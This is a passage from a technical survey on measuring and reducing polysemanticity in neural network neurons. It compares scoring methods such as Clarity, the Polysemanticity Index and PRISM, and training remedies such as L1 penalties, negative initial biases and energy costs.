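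**Negative responses.** The formula for r leaves out negative responses, so the second neuron in the rotated example, with weights −0.71 and 0.71, still has an r of 1. With a ReLU this is partly reasonable, since the first feature alone never activates the neuron. But when both features are present, the first still suppresses the neuron's response to the second, and a test with one feature at a time cannot show that. Leaving out negative responses is a more serious mistake in a layer without a ReLU. In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, every stable chance collision pairs a positive weight with a negative one, so r would be 1 for all of these polysemantic units. Taking absolute values of the responses fixes this. For a task in which features could be negative, Jermyn and colleagues themselves added together a neuron's responses to +1 and −1 for each feature.

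**Weak responses.** One way to deal with the neuron with 500 tiny responses is to ignore any response below, say, 1 per cent of the strongest. A penalty with this rule would leave a loophole, because it would ignore 500 responses that are each 0.9 per cent of the strongest, even though they add up to 4.5 times the strongest.

The bias can also produce spurious responses. A neuron with a weight of 1 on one feature, no weight on the other 511, and a bias of 0.2 has an activation of 1.2 on its own feature and 0.2 on each of the others, so r is only about 0.01. Subtracting the neuron's activation on an empty input would correct this. The correction matters for the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, whose polysemantic neurons tend to have positive biases. The weights of these neurons also carry information about many features, so the bias is only part of the reason their r is low.

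A neuron's score depends on how related features are counted. A neuron that responds equally to left-facing and right-facing dog heads has r = 0.5 if these are two features and r = 1 if they are one. In the logical formulas of Kong and colleagues, each clause requires four variables to be true. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each of the four and a bias of −3 activates only when all four are true, so it detects one clause perfectly and is monosemantic if the features are clauses. If the features are single variables, presented one at a time, it never activates and has r = 0, the same score as a neuron that never activates on any input.

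Features that always occur together raise a similar difficulty. Elhage and colleagues found that when a network lacks room for both features of such a pair, it may represent only their sum. A neuron that represents the sum has r = 0.5, but r is measured on inputs the network never saw in training. The experimenter can settle these questions by definition in synthetic tasks, but not in real models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that judgements about monosemanticity there depend on how finely one divides up meanings, on the inputs, and on the evaluation procedure.

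### From neurons to a whole network

Researchers usually want one figure for a network, and how they average the neurons' scores can matter as much as which score they use. Jermyn and colleagues report both the fraction of neurons that are monosemantic and the number of monosemantic neurons per feature. In the network described earlier, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron and five had two, for a total of 513. That is only half of the 1,024 neurons but almost exactly one per feature, so the network looks much better by the second measure. The second measure can mislead, though, because 512 neurons all dedicated to the same feature would give the same ratio as one neuron for each feature.

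Dead neurons, which never activate, have r = 0, so an average of r counts them as extremely polysemantic. Their effective number is 0/0, and adding a small constant to the denominator turns this into zero, a better score than any working neuron can get. Smooth activation functions such as GELU cause another problem because they can produce slightly negative activations. If all of a neuron's responses are negative and the highest is −0.05, the formula for r gives minus 500 million. This does not affect a count of neurons with r above 0.999, but it would ruin an average.

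To exclude idle neurons, Abedsoltan and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their weights and kept the smallest set that accounted for 99.9 per cent of the total. In layers of 4,096 neurons, this left about 3,880 active neurons with ReLU and 430 with GELU. They then scored only the neurons whose weights lined up with a single cluster. Among these, 66 per cent were monosemantic with ReLU and 46 per cent with GELU, so ReLU looks better. But as a share of all active neurons, the monosemantic ones make up about 10 per cent with ReLU and 36 per cent with GELU, which puts GELU ahead. As a share of the whole layer, they make up about 10 per cent with ReLU and 4 per cent with GELU, so ReLU is ahead again.

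### Which scores training can use

The fraction of neurons with r above 0.999 would not work as a penalty because it has no useful gradient. Small changes to the weights don't change the fraction unless they move a neuron across the threshold. Yang and colleagues object to penalising the number of non-zero weights for the same reason.

The score r has a gradient almost everywhere. If m is the strongest response and S is the sum, raising any other positive response lowers r at the rate m/S². A penalty of 1 − r therefore pushes all the weaker positive responses down equally hard, whatever their size.

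Yang and colleagues show that minimising the effective number, by contrast, shrinks every entry smaller than Σaⱼ²/Σ|aⱼ| and enlarges every entry above that level. For (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) the level is about 0.69, so the strongest response grows and the other three shrink, with the most pressure on the weakest. For (1, 1, 0, 0) the level is exactly 1, and neither of the two equal responses moves. If they differ slightly, the larger grows and the smaller shrinks, but the pressure is weak at first, and it is weakest for neurons that respond equally to two features.

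With the squared share, the pressure on a weaker response is proportional to its size. Training would act mostly on a neuron's second and third meanings and very little on negligible ones, so it would rarely push a response all the way to zero.

D also has a gradient wherever a feature's direction is not zero, but this gradient changes only the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so it does not push features to line up with neurons. The total of D has no gradient once it reaches its maximum, even if every feature is in superposition. Training on a score computed from activations cannot revive a dead ReLU neuron, because small changes to the neuron's weights leave all its activations at zero.

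## Scoring a neuron in a real network, and testing the score

Researchers score a neuron in a real network by measuring how much the inputs that activate it have in common, because they have no list of features to present one at a time. They run a large set of images or texts through the network and keep the few dozen that activate the neuron most. A second, already trained model turns each of these into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists. The researchers then group the embeddings into clusters and compute a score from the distances within or between clusters.

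### Similarity among the top examples

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) propose two scores of this kind for image networks. They take a neuron's top-activating images, crop each one to the part that activated the neuron, and embed the crops with a large vision model such as DINOv2. The similarity s(u, v) of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

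Clarity is the average similarity over all pairs of the n images:

Clarity = Σ s(vᵢ, vⱼ) / n(n − 1),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images. If every embedding has length one, this equals (‖Σvᵢ‖² − n) / n(n − 1), which is much quicker to compute because it does not require comparing every pair.

For the Polysemanticity score, Dreyer and colleagues divide the images into two clusters and add up the embeddings in each, which gives two vectors V₁ and V₂. The score is

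Polysemanticity = 1 − s(V₁, V₂).

The table gives both scores for five imaginary neurons with 30 top images each. Images with unrelated themes have a similarity of 0. Images with the same theme have a similarity of 1, except in the second row, where varied backgrounds reduce it to 0.5. The two clusters in that row are equal in size.

| Top 30 images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| One theme | 1 | 0 |
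| One theme, varied backgrounds | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Two themes, 15 images each | 0.48 | 1 |
| One theme in 29 images, one stray image | 0.93 | 1 |
| 30 unrelated images | 0 | 1 |

Clarity is almost the same for the neuron with varied backgrounds and the neuron with two themes. The polysemanticity score separates them, because adding up 15 embeddings averages out the backgrounds. But it gives a single stray image as much weight as a second theme, and it cannot distinguish two themes from thirty.

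The two scores can also differ on which of two real networks is easier to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues trained one network to tell animals from objects and another of the same design to sort the same images into 26 classes. The 26-class network had higher average Clarity (44.3 against 37.4 per cent) but also higher Polysemanticity (91.9 against 85.3 per cent).

To compare the scores with human judgement, Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 200 people online. In the study of polysemanticity, participants looked at a neuron's top 20 image patches and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The correlations between the scores and people's answers were above 0.74, and Polysemanticity predicted the answers to this question better than Clarity did. This is good evidence that the score can replace a person looking at the top images. But participants saw only those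 images, so their answers can't show whether the images represent everything the neuron does.

### Comparing the clusters with chance

A clustering algorithm will divide even a random set of images into clusters, so the Polysemanticity Index compares each of its measurements with the value on randomised data. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* presents the index and applies it to ResNet-50, an image classifier whose neurons are channels, each applied at every position in the image. For each channel, the method takes the 50 image patches that activate it most, embeds them with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and measures three things.

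- S is how well the clusters are separated. If a is a patch's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). S is the average silhouette, for whichever number of clusters from two to five makes it highest.
- Q is how well the clusters match the class labels of the images. It equals 2I/(H₁ + H₂), where I is the information that clusters and labels share and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they correspond exactly.
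- D is how clearly each cluster has a name. CLIP compares the cluster's average embedding with 1,602 short text prompts, and D is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over clusters.

Each measurement X is then converted to a number between 0 and 1,

X̂ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = (X − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of X over 20 randomised versions of the data. The index is the product Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂. A neuron at chance level gets 0.5 on each factor and 0.125 overall.

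In the last block of ResNet-50, the index distinguished real neurons from randomised ones with an AUROC of 0.987. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result shows that the top patches of real neurons are not random collections, but not that the index separates polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones, because a neuron that responds only to dog faces also has non-random patches.

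The individual factors also have problems. D depends on whether each cluster has a clear name, but not on whether the names differ, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" give a high D. If the class labels distinguish dog breeds, Q may be high as well. The randomisation for S rotates all the embeddings together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The clusters should therefore be just as well separated afterwards, and Ŝ should be close to 0.5 for every neuron. That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 1.000 that the paper reports for Ŝ alone.

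The index is higher in the last block than in the one before, and the paper concludes that polysemanticity increases with depth. But neurons in the earlier block tend to respond to textures such as fur and stripes. Since these textures occur in many classes, Q would be low for such neurons even if they had several meanings. The difference between blocks may therefore partly reflect how well the labels match what the neurons in each block respond to.

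Scores of this type usually depend on a number of clusters chosen by hand, a weakness that Lee, Kwon and colleagues point out in earlier methods in *SPICE*. *DPMI*, a 2026 index by Gupta and Kumar, who also created the Polysemanticity Index, avoids this. It fits each neuron's data with a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and uses a Dirichlet process, a statistical prior that does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It then weights the number of clusters by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Two distant clusters therefore count for more than two that nearly coincide.

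### Predicting activations from a description

Another way to score a neuron is to describe it in a few words and check how well the description predicts its activation on all inputs, including those where the neuron activates weakly or not at all. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method for splitting neurons after training, uses a score of this type, SIM@1, based on earlier work by Oikarinen and Weng. The description is the single concept that best explains the neuron on one set of images. A model trained on images and text then estimates how strongly that concept is present in each image of a separate test set. SIM@1 is the correlation between the activations predicted from these estimates and the neuron's actual activations.

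In the ideal case where a neuron's activation is the sum of k independent features with equal variance, its correlation with any one of them is 1/√k. That gives 0.71 for two features and 0.5 for four.

The neurons that Bağcı and colleagues examined in DINOv2 had an average SIM@1 of only 0.105. According to the formula, a neuron with this score would respond equally to about 90 features. But the score is also low if the list of concepts lacks the right one, or if the model that detects the concept makes mistakes, so a low SIM@1 does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron can also have a high score if its second meaning is rare, because a rare meaning barely affects the correlation.

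In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues give each neuron of a language model five descriptions instead of one. They collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of the neuron's activations, embed them, and divide them into five clusters. Another language model describes what the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster have in common. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the five descriptions, and a lower score means a more polysemantic neuron. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had labelled "possibly monosemantic" received several very different descriptions.

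Kopf and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were accurate. For each description, a language model wrote ten texts that fitted it, and the researchers compared the neuron's activations on these texts with those on 1,000 random texts. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gives only one description. This comparison favours PRISM because it uses the best of five descriptions. The average over all five was 0.65, about the same as the earlier method, and for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.52, barely above chance. Many of the descriptions therefore predicted the neuron's activations poorly, yet all five count equally towards its polysemanticity score. Some neurons may look polysemantic only because their inaccurate descriptions differ from one another.

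### Scores without an embedding model

The Tversky score needs neither labels nor an embedding model. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, designed it for the units of sparse autoencoders. They count a unit as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. If A and B are the sets of units active on two images, the similarity of the images is

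|A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A∖B| + β|B∖A|),

where A∖B contains the units active only on the first image and B∖A those active only on the second. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so the similarity is the number of shared units divided by the number active on either image. If units 1, 2 and 3 are active on one image and units 1, 2 and 4 on another, the similarity is 2/4. A unit's score is the average similarity between pairs of images on which it is active.

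The score relies on the assumption that a concept usually appears in a typical context. For example, images that activate a unit for bird wings often also activate units for beaks and feathers. In one autoencoder, a unit whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05, while a unit for islands and musical instruments scored 0.12. A score based on embeddings ranked them the other way round. The assumption is less suitable for a concept that occurs in many different contexts, so a unit for the colour red could get a low score although it has only one meaning.

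This score would be harder to use on ordinary neurons. If the other neurons in the layer are polysemantic, two images can share many active neurons without having anything in common. The similarity expected by chance also depends on how often neurons are active. If each neuron is active on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others, it is roughly p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 when p is 0.01 and 0.33 when p is 0.5. Training on the score could therefore improve it just by making neurons active more often, which would probably make them harder to understand.

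A score can also use the neuron's weights alone. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compares a neuron's outgoing weights with the direction that makes a language model predict each token in its vocabulary. The score is the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of these similarities, which is high when the neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. This takes little compute, but it measures whether the neuron's effect is concentrated on a few tokens, not whether those tokens are related. A neuron that promotes five Korean tokens and five tokens from HTTP requests would score highly. A neuron with one clear meaning that acts mainly on later layers, without favouring particular tokens, would score near zero.

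### Meanings at weak activations

Suppose a million inputs include 1,000 recipes and 20,000 legal contracts, and a neuron has an activation of 10 on each recipe and 5 on each contract. The top 50 examples are all recipes, so Clarity is high and Polysemanticity is low. Yet the contracts account for 91 per cent of the neuron's total activation.

Bolukbasi and colleagues called a related effect an interpretability illusion. In the language model BERT, a neuron's top examples from one dataset could suggest a single simple concept, while its top examples from another dataset suggested a different one. Adding more examples from the same dataset does not help if that dataset contains few examples of the other concept.

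*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes a unit in a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. Its automatically generated label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but the unit was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so the label covers only a small part of what it represents.

The obvious remedy is to sample inputs from the whole range of activations, but then we must decide which weak activations to count, since some reflect a second meaning and others are just interference. Bağcı and colleagues faced this problem when they applied their method to language models. The standard test counted a unit as active above 1 per cent of its maximum, which can include responses that have little to do with its strongest ones, so they repeated the evaluation with thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The neuron in the example above would count as responding only to recipes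 at a threshold of 75 per cent, but to contracts as well at 25 per cent.

### Which inputs count as related

When a score uses embeddings, the embedding model determines which inputs count as similar. Another study by Dreyer and colleagues gives reasonable support for trusting such models. Participants saw three groups of images, two of which came from the same neuron, and had to find the odd one out. They were right 85.6 per cent of the time, while the embeddings were right more than 97 per cent of the time. Dreyer and colleagues caution that online participants often hurry and that an embedding model may be unreliable on unfamiliar material. For a network that detects skin cancer, they used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions.

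Embedding models also differ in how similar they make images look overall. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different images in three models, and found 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. When they used each model to compute an existing monosemanticity score for the same sparse autoencoders, CLIP consistently gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest. Comparing the scores of two networks is therefore meaningless if they were computed with different embedding models.

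Even an ideal embedding model would not settle what counts as one concept. Consider a neuron that responds to texts about weddings, funerals and graduations. One could say that it has three meanings or just one, "ceremonies". If it has one, the network might use the neuron as a building block for more specific concepts, for example by combining it with a neuron that responds to couples to represent a wedding. A clustering algorithm would probably find three clusters in either case. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that Clarity is low for very abstract concepts, whose examples look unrelated at first glance.

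The opposite mistake is also possible. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a zebra's stripes and a striped fish's are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may treat them very differently. A neuron that responds to both could then score as monosemantic even though the network uses them for different purposes.

For image networks, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether a neuron's top 20 images show a single coherent visual feature. This avoids choosing a similarity threshold, but the judgment then depends on what GPT-5.4 counts as a single feature. The paper therefore treats its results as evidence about trends across large groups of neurons.

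### Words with several meanings

Words with several senses let us measure part of this problem. A neuron may respond to both financial banks and river banks, and so look polysemantic, because it detects the word "bank" before the network has determined which sense applies.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* investigates how often this happens, using 407 words from texts in which people had marked the sense of each word. It compares the neurons' activations for pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine language models, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for pairs that shared only a word than for pairs that shared only a meaning. In the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076.

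The study expresses the difference as a proportion of the full range:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different).

R is positive if the word matters more than the meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late layers, as one would expect if the network gradually determines the intended sense.

The study also looked for "form detectors" in GPT-2, which are individual neurons that respond to a particular word consistently and more strongly than to other words. Of these, 67.3 per cent did not distinguish the word's senses, meaning that their average activations for two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. Only 0.1 per cent had a difference of more than two standard deviations. The selection method partly explains this, because it favours neurons whose activation is steady across all sentences containing the word,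 and a neuron that responds to only one sense would not be steady.

The figure of 67.3 per cent is a share of form detectors, not of all neurons flagged as polysemantic. Correcting a standard polysemanticity score for this effect reclassified 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer, and an average of 10.4 per cent across all layers. The study reports these figures as lower bounds because the correction covers only 50 form detectors per word. Even so, they suggest that most neurons flagged in GPT-2 are not simply word detectors.

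The confound still matters when the score is used as a training penalty. If the score counts the two senses of "bank" as separate features, the penalty would discourage neurons that detect the word. The network probably needs such neurons in its early layers, since it has to recognise a word before it can use context to determine the word's meaning.

### Testing a score before training on it

A score needs a null baseline, which is its value for unrelated inputs. Bağcı and colleagues used embeddings from CLIP and found that the original neurons of DINOv2 had an average Clarity of 0.599. In the version of CLIP that Filus and Pokuciński tested, different images had an average similarity of 0.52. If the same baseline applies here, the neurons' average Clarity is only about 16 per cent of the way from the value for unrelated images to the value for identical ones, since (0.599 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52)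 ≈ 0.16. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different versions of CLIP and different images.

A score must distinguish polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones, as well as beat chance. Testing this requires examples where the answer is known. Dreyer and colleagues created some for a control question in their user study by mixing the top images of two neurons that each had a clear theme. The same mixtures could test a score. Adding together the activations of two such neurons on every input would also show whether the score detects a second meaning at weak activations.

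Gupta and Kumar tested their index on a toy benchmark with known answers. Its Spearman correlation with the true polysemanticity was 0.755, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and its AUROC was 0.877. Both results were better than those of seven other scores. The Dirichlet process contributed little, since removing it lowered the correlation by only 0.040 to 0.045. They also tested the index on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), where Fourier analysis provides an independent measure of polysemanticity. There the correlation was only 0.255. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the index accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the true ranking, compared with 57 per cent on the toy benchmark. Gupta and Kumar also report that language models are considerably more polysemantic than vision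 models, but the index is weak support for comparing such different networks because its accuracy varied so much between two small test cases.

The ranking of neurons should also stay about the same when arbitrary settings change, and the Polysemanticity Index does poorly on this test. The Spearman correlation between its rankings with 50 and 40 patches was only about 0.42, and between those with 50 and 10 patches it was 0.21. When the text encoder was changed, the correlation between the old and new values of D was 0.21. If the ranking depends this strongly on arbitrary settings, a penalty would target different neurons when those settings change.

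A score can also be checked against other scores that use different embedding models. Bağcı and colleagues compared twelve sets of units from the same layer, including the original neurons and the output of a method called Semi-NMF. Three vision-language models rated the top images of the Semi-NMF units the most coherent, but these units had lower Clarity than the original neurons (55.9 against 59.9 per cent). In a separate experiment, Bağcı and colleagues built units from the centres of clusters in the network's activations. These units did especially well on a score that measures similarity in the same activation space, but worse than the main method on the other two measures. Training on a score would create the same risk, so at least one of the scores used for checking should use a different embedding model.

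Interventions can show whether the meanings that a score detects affect the network's output. The experiments with words in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* are a good example to follow. The study replaced the activations of selected GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when the model predicts text less well. For neurons selective for one sense of a word, this raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons that did not distinguish the senses, the changes were 0.17 and −0.07, so the classification of the neurons predicted the effect of the intervention.

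The evidence for the Polysemanticity Index is less convincing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* took ten neurons with high scores and replaced the patch that activated each neuron most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. The paper takes this as confirmation that the clusters are real. But a neuron with two meanings should respond strongly to patches from both clusters, so the drop needs an explanation. The experiment also included no neurons with low scores, so it cannot show that neurons with high scores are more polysemantic.

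Finally, a penalty needs a gradient that is practical to compute, and most of these scores do not have one. Clarity depends on the embeddings of the top images, which come from a separate model, so the network's weights only affect which images are in the top set. A small change to a weight usually leaves that set unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Updating the set also takes a lot of compute. For the 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet-50, computing the Polysemanticity Index requires searching the whole dataset and then embedding about 100,000 patches.

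One solution is to weight each pair of inputs by the neuron's activations aᵢ and aⱼ:

M = Σ aᵢaⱼ s(vᵢ, vⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ,

where both sums run over pairs of different inputs. The score that Bağcı and colleagues used for similarity in the network's own space has this form, although they used it only for evaluation. The derivative of M with respect to aᵢ is proportional to

Σ aⱼ (s(vᵢ, vⱼ) − M),

where the sum runs over the other inputs. Training to increase M would therefore lower the neuron's activation on inputs that are less similar to the others than average, and raise it on inputs that are more similar. If the embeddings come from a fixed outside model, researchers can compute them once before training, and the faster formula for Clarity works here too.

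Rare features are still a problem because training computes each gradient on a small batch of inputs. If a neuron's second meaning occurs in one input in 100,000, a batch of 10,000 will contain no examples of it about 90 per cent of the time, and the penalty then has no effect on that meaning. The kurtosis score avoids this problem because it uses only the weights. Computing it for the 36,864 MLP neurons of the smallest GPT-2 takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the model on 11,500 tokens, while a typical training batch contains hundreds of thousands. But the scores whose gradients take the least compute are not necessarily the ones that best measure whether a neuron's meanings are related.

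## Penalising activity: sparse activations and negative biases

The simplest penalty is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of a layer's absolute activations. It does not use a polysemanticity score and takes very little extra computation, and it removed superposition from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Its gradient pushes every non-zero activation towards zero with the same strength, λ, however small the activation is. Weak activations therefore reach exactly zero, and most neurons are inactive on most inputs.

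### What the L1 penalty rewards

Suppose a layer represents a feature as a direction of length one. If the direction lies along a single neuron, the activations are (1, 0) and the penalty is 1. If the feature is spread equally over two neurons, the activations are (0.71, 0.71) and the penalty is 1.41. The next layer can read the feature equally well from either arrangement, so training lowers the total loss by moving the feature onto one neuron. A penalty on the squares of the activations would not have this effect, because it would be 1 in both cases.

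The argument assumes that only one feature is present. Take two features, each with its own neuron. When both are present, the activations are (1, 1) and the penalty is 2. Now rotate the two directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), in a layer that allows negative activations. When both features are present, their contributions add up to (1.41, 0), and the penalty is 1.41. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the average penalty is 2p for the separate neurons and √2(2p − p²) for the mixed ones. The mixed neurons have the lower average penalty once p exceeds 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The L1 penalty therefore favours giving rare features their own neurons, but can favour mixing common features across neurons.

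Even for rare features, the penalty measures how much activity each input produces, not how many meanings each neuron has. If 100 features occur one at a time, the penalty is the same whether each has its own neuron or they share ten, as in the chance collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe.

The network can also lower the penalty without changing what any neuron responds to. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias halves its activation, and doubling its outgoing weights restores the original output. Designers need to penalise large weights as well to prevent this.

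### Clean neurons at no cost in toy networks

Jermyn and colleagues tried to make neurons monosemantic by changing how training starts. Their main task, described earlier, is to recover 512 features from 64 numbers with a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. Each feature is present in one input in 64, so an input contains eight features on average. They used two other tasks. In the re-projection task, the network receives the same 64 numbers but has to output 64 numbers that are a different random mixture of the features. In the absolute-value task, features can be negative, and a network with 2,048 neurons has to output the absolute value of each one. All three tasks use squared error as the loss.

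Networks trained on the main task at different learning rates reached nearly the same loss with very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, while at the highest rates almost every feature had its own neuron. The number of monosemantic neurons did not drift after the loss levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the solutions are separate minima, with no path of equal loss between them.

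The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Because the network compresses 512 features into 64 numbers, a neuron tuned to one feature also receives small inputs from many others. A negative bias works as a threshold that can block these inputs. With a bias of −0.3, a stray input of 0.2 leaves the neuron inactive, while an input of 1 from its own feature gives an activation of 0.7.

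Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all the biases near −1. The typical input to a neuron was only about 1/8, so no neuron activated and all the gradients were zero. To get training started, they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved them towards zero until some neurons activated. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the finished network is at a minimum of the ordinary task loss.

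With this starting bias, the networks became highly monosemantic even at very low learning rates, and the loss was no higher than before. The exact starting value mattered little as long as it was more negative than about −√ε, where ε is the probability that a feature is present. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the neurons were then monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. The method also worked for the re-projection task, an important check because that task does not require the network to output the features one by one. With GELU neurons, the starting bias had to be much closer to a particular value, near −1.

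Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks with L1 penalties of various strengths. The network with negative initial biases was about as monosemantic as the best of these, and its task loss was at least as low. Strengthening the L1 penalty leaves fewer neurons polysemantic but hurts task performance, a tradeoff that negative initial biases avoid. They do require tuning, because the biases must not decay before the network has learned the features. The two methods can also be combined.

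Width made a large difference. Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were about as many neurons as features, and after that it mainly added monosemantic neurons. The effect of the negative start on the loss also depended on width:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with the negative start, compared with an ordinary start |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
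| More than 512 | Lower |

This is roughly what we would expect from the toy models of superposition, since preventing features from sharing neurons does harm mainly when neurons are scarce.

### The neurons that stayed polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons. With 64 input numbers, every network trained from negative initial biases had exactly 65 neurons with positive biases. With 32 inputs there were 33, and with 128 there were 130.

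Jermyn and colleagues found that together these neurons slightly raise the network's estimate of every feature, in proportion to how strongly the feature seems to be present. This improves the estimates because a monosemantic neuron outputs zero below its threshold, even though a weak signal may be real. The correction is almost perfectly linear, and a linear map from 64 numbers has at most 64 independent dimensions, so more neurons would add nothing to it. This explains why the group is about as large as the input, though nobody has explained why it has one extra neuron.

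These 65 neurons would score badly on any measure of polysemanticity, but people understand their function well. A penalty that removed them would worsen the network's estimates without making the network much easier to understand.

The method failed when too many features were present at once. The number of monosemantic neurons began to fall when an average input contained about 16 features, a quarter of the number of input dimensions (64). At about 128 features per input, almost no monosemantic neurons were left. An input's 64 values can determine which of the 512 features are present only if few of them are. When more are present, the network has to make rough estimates from all 64 values, and penalising the neurons cannot supply the missing information.

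Very rare features caused a different problem, because the network took so long to learn them that the negative biases had mostly decayed by then. Jermyn and colleagues expect slower decay to solve this. Similarly, starting with negative biases was not enough in the absolute-value task, where the network also needed slower decay or a higher learning rate. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses in this task, but training often failed to find those solutions.

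One remedy would be to penalise non-negative biases throughout training. In preliminary experiments, this produced more monosemantic networks than ordinary initialisation did, but Jermyn and colleagues had not settled how strong the penalty should be.

### When an energy cost separates the features

The features in these experiments are absent from most inputs, but other properties, such as the position of an object in a picture, always have some value. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied such properties, which they call factors, to explain why many neurons in the brain respond to only one thing. Their explanation combines a constraint that activations cannot be negative with an energy penalty equal to the average sum of squared activations.

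An example shows why the combination works. Let two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents e₁ alone needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative, so its activation is e₁ + 1. Its average squared activation is the variance plus the squared mean, 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, so the total for two such neurons is 8/3.

Suppose instead that the neurons represent the mixtures (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. The variances are the same, but each mixture can fall as low as −√2, so each neuron needs a bias of √2. The penalty is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3 per neuron, or 14/3 in total. Mixing raises the penalty because the bias must be large enough to offset both factors when they lower the neuron's activity at the same time.

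In general, let Mⱼₖ be the weight of factor k in neuron j. If each factor has variance σ² and ranges from −a to a, the lowest possible energy for given weights is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|,

where C is the total variance of the neurons and the sum runs over all neurons and all ordered pairs of different factors. Whittington and colleagues hold C constant, since the network could otherwise save energy by representing nothing. Only the second term can then change, and it is zero exactly when no neuron has weights on two factors. This term is in effect a polysemanticity score that follows from the energy cost without anyone having to design it.

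Experiments with six independent factors agreed with the theory. A linear network with one hidden layer learned separate neurons for each factor when training included a non-negativity constraint, the energy penalty and a penalty on large weights. Removing any one of the three produced mixed neurons. An L1 penalty did not separate the factors at any strength that Whittington and colleagues tried. It did separate six categories that appeared one at a time, as expected from the earlier calculation about rare and common features.

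The original paper's second theorem was too broad. A corrected version credits Jacob Zavatone-Veth with spotting the error and gives a counterexample. A pair of ReLU neurons can represent a number without any bias if one responds to its positive part and the other to its negative part. Four neurons can represent the two mixtures this way, and each neuron then depends on both factors. The energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear arrangement with read-out weights of the same total size.

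Pairs of neurons for e₁ and e₂ themselves would also have an energy of 2/3, so the energy penalty no longer favours separate neurons once the network can use ReLUs in this way. An L1 penalty would even favour the mixed neurons, averaging 0.94 for them and 1 for the separate ones.

The evidence for ordinary nonlinear networks is experimental. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, Whittington and colleagues found that every layer separated the factors when the input was a linear mixture of them. When they cubed each input value first, only the later layers separated the factors.

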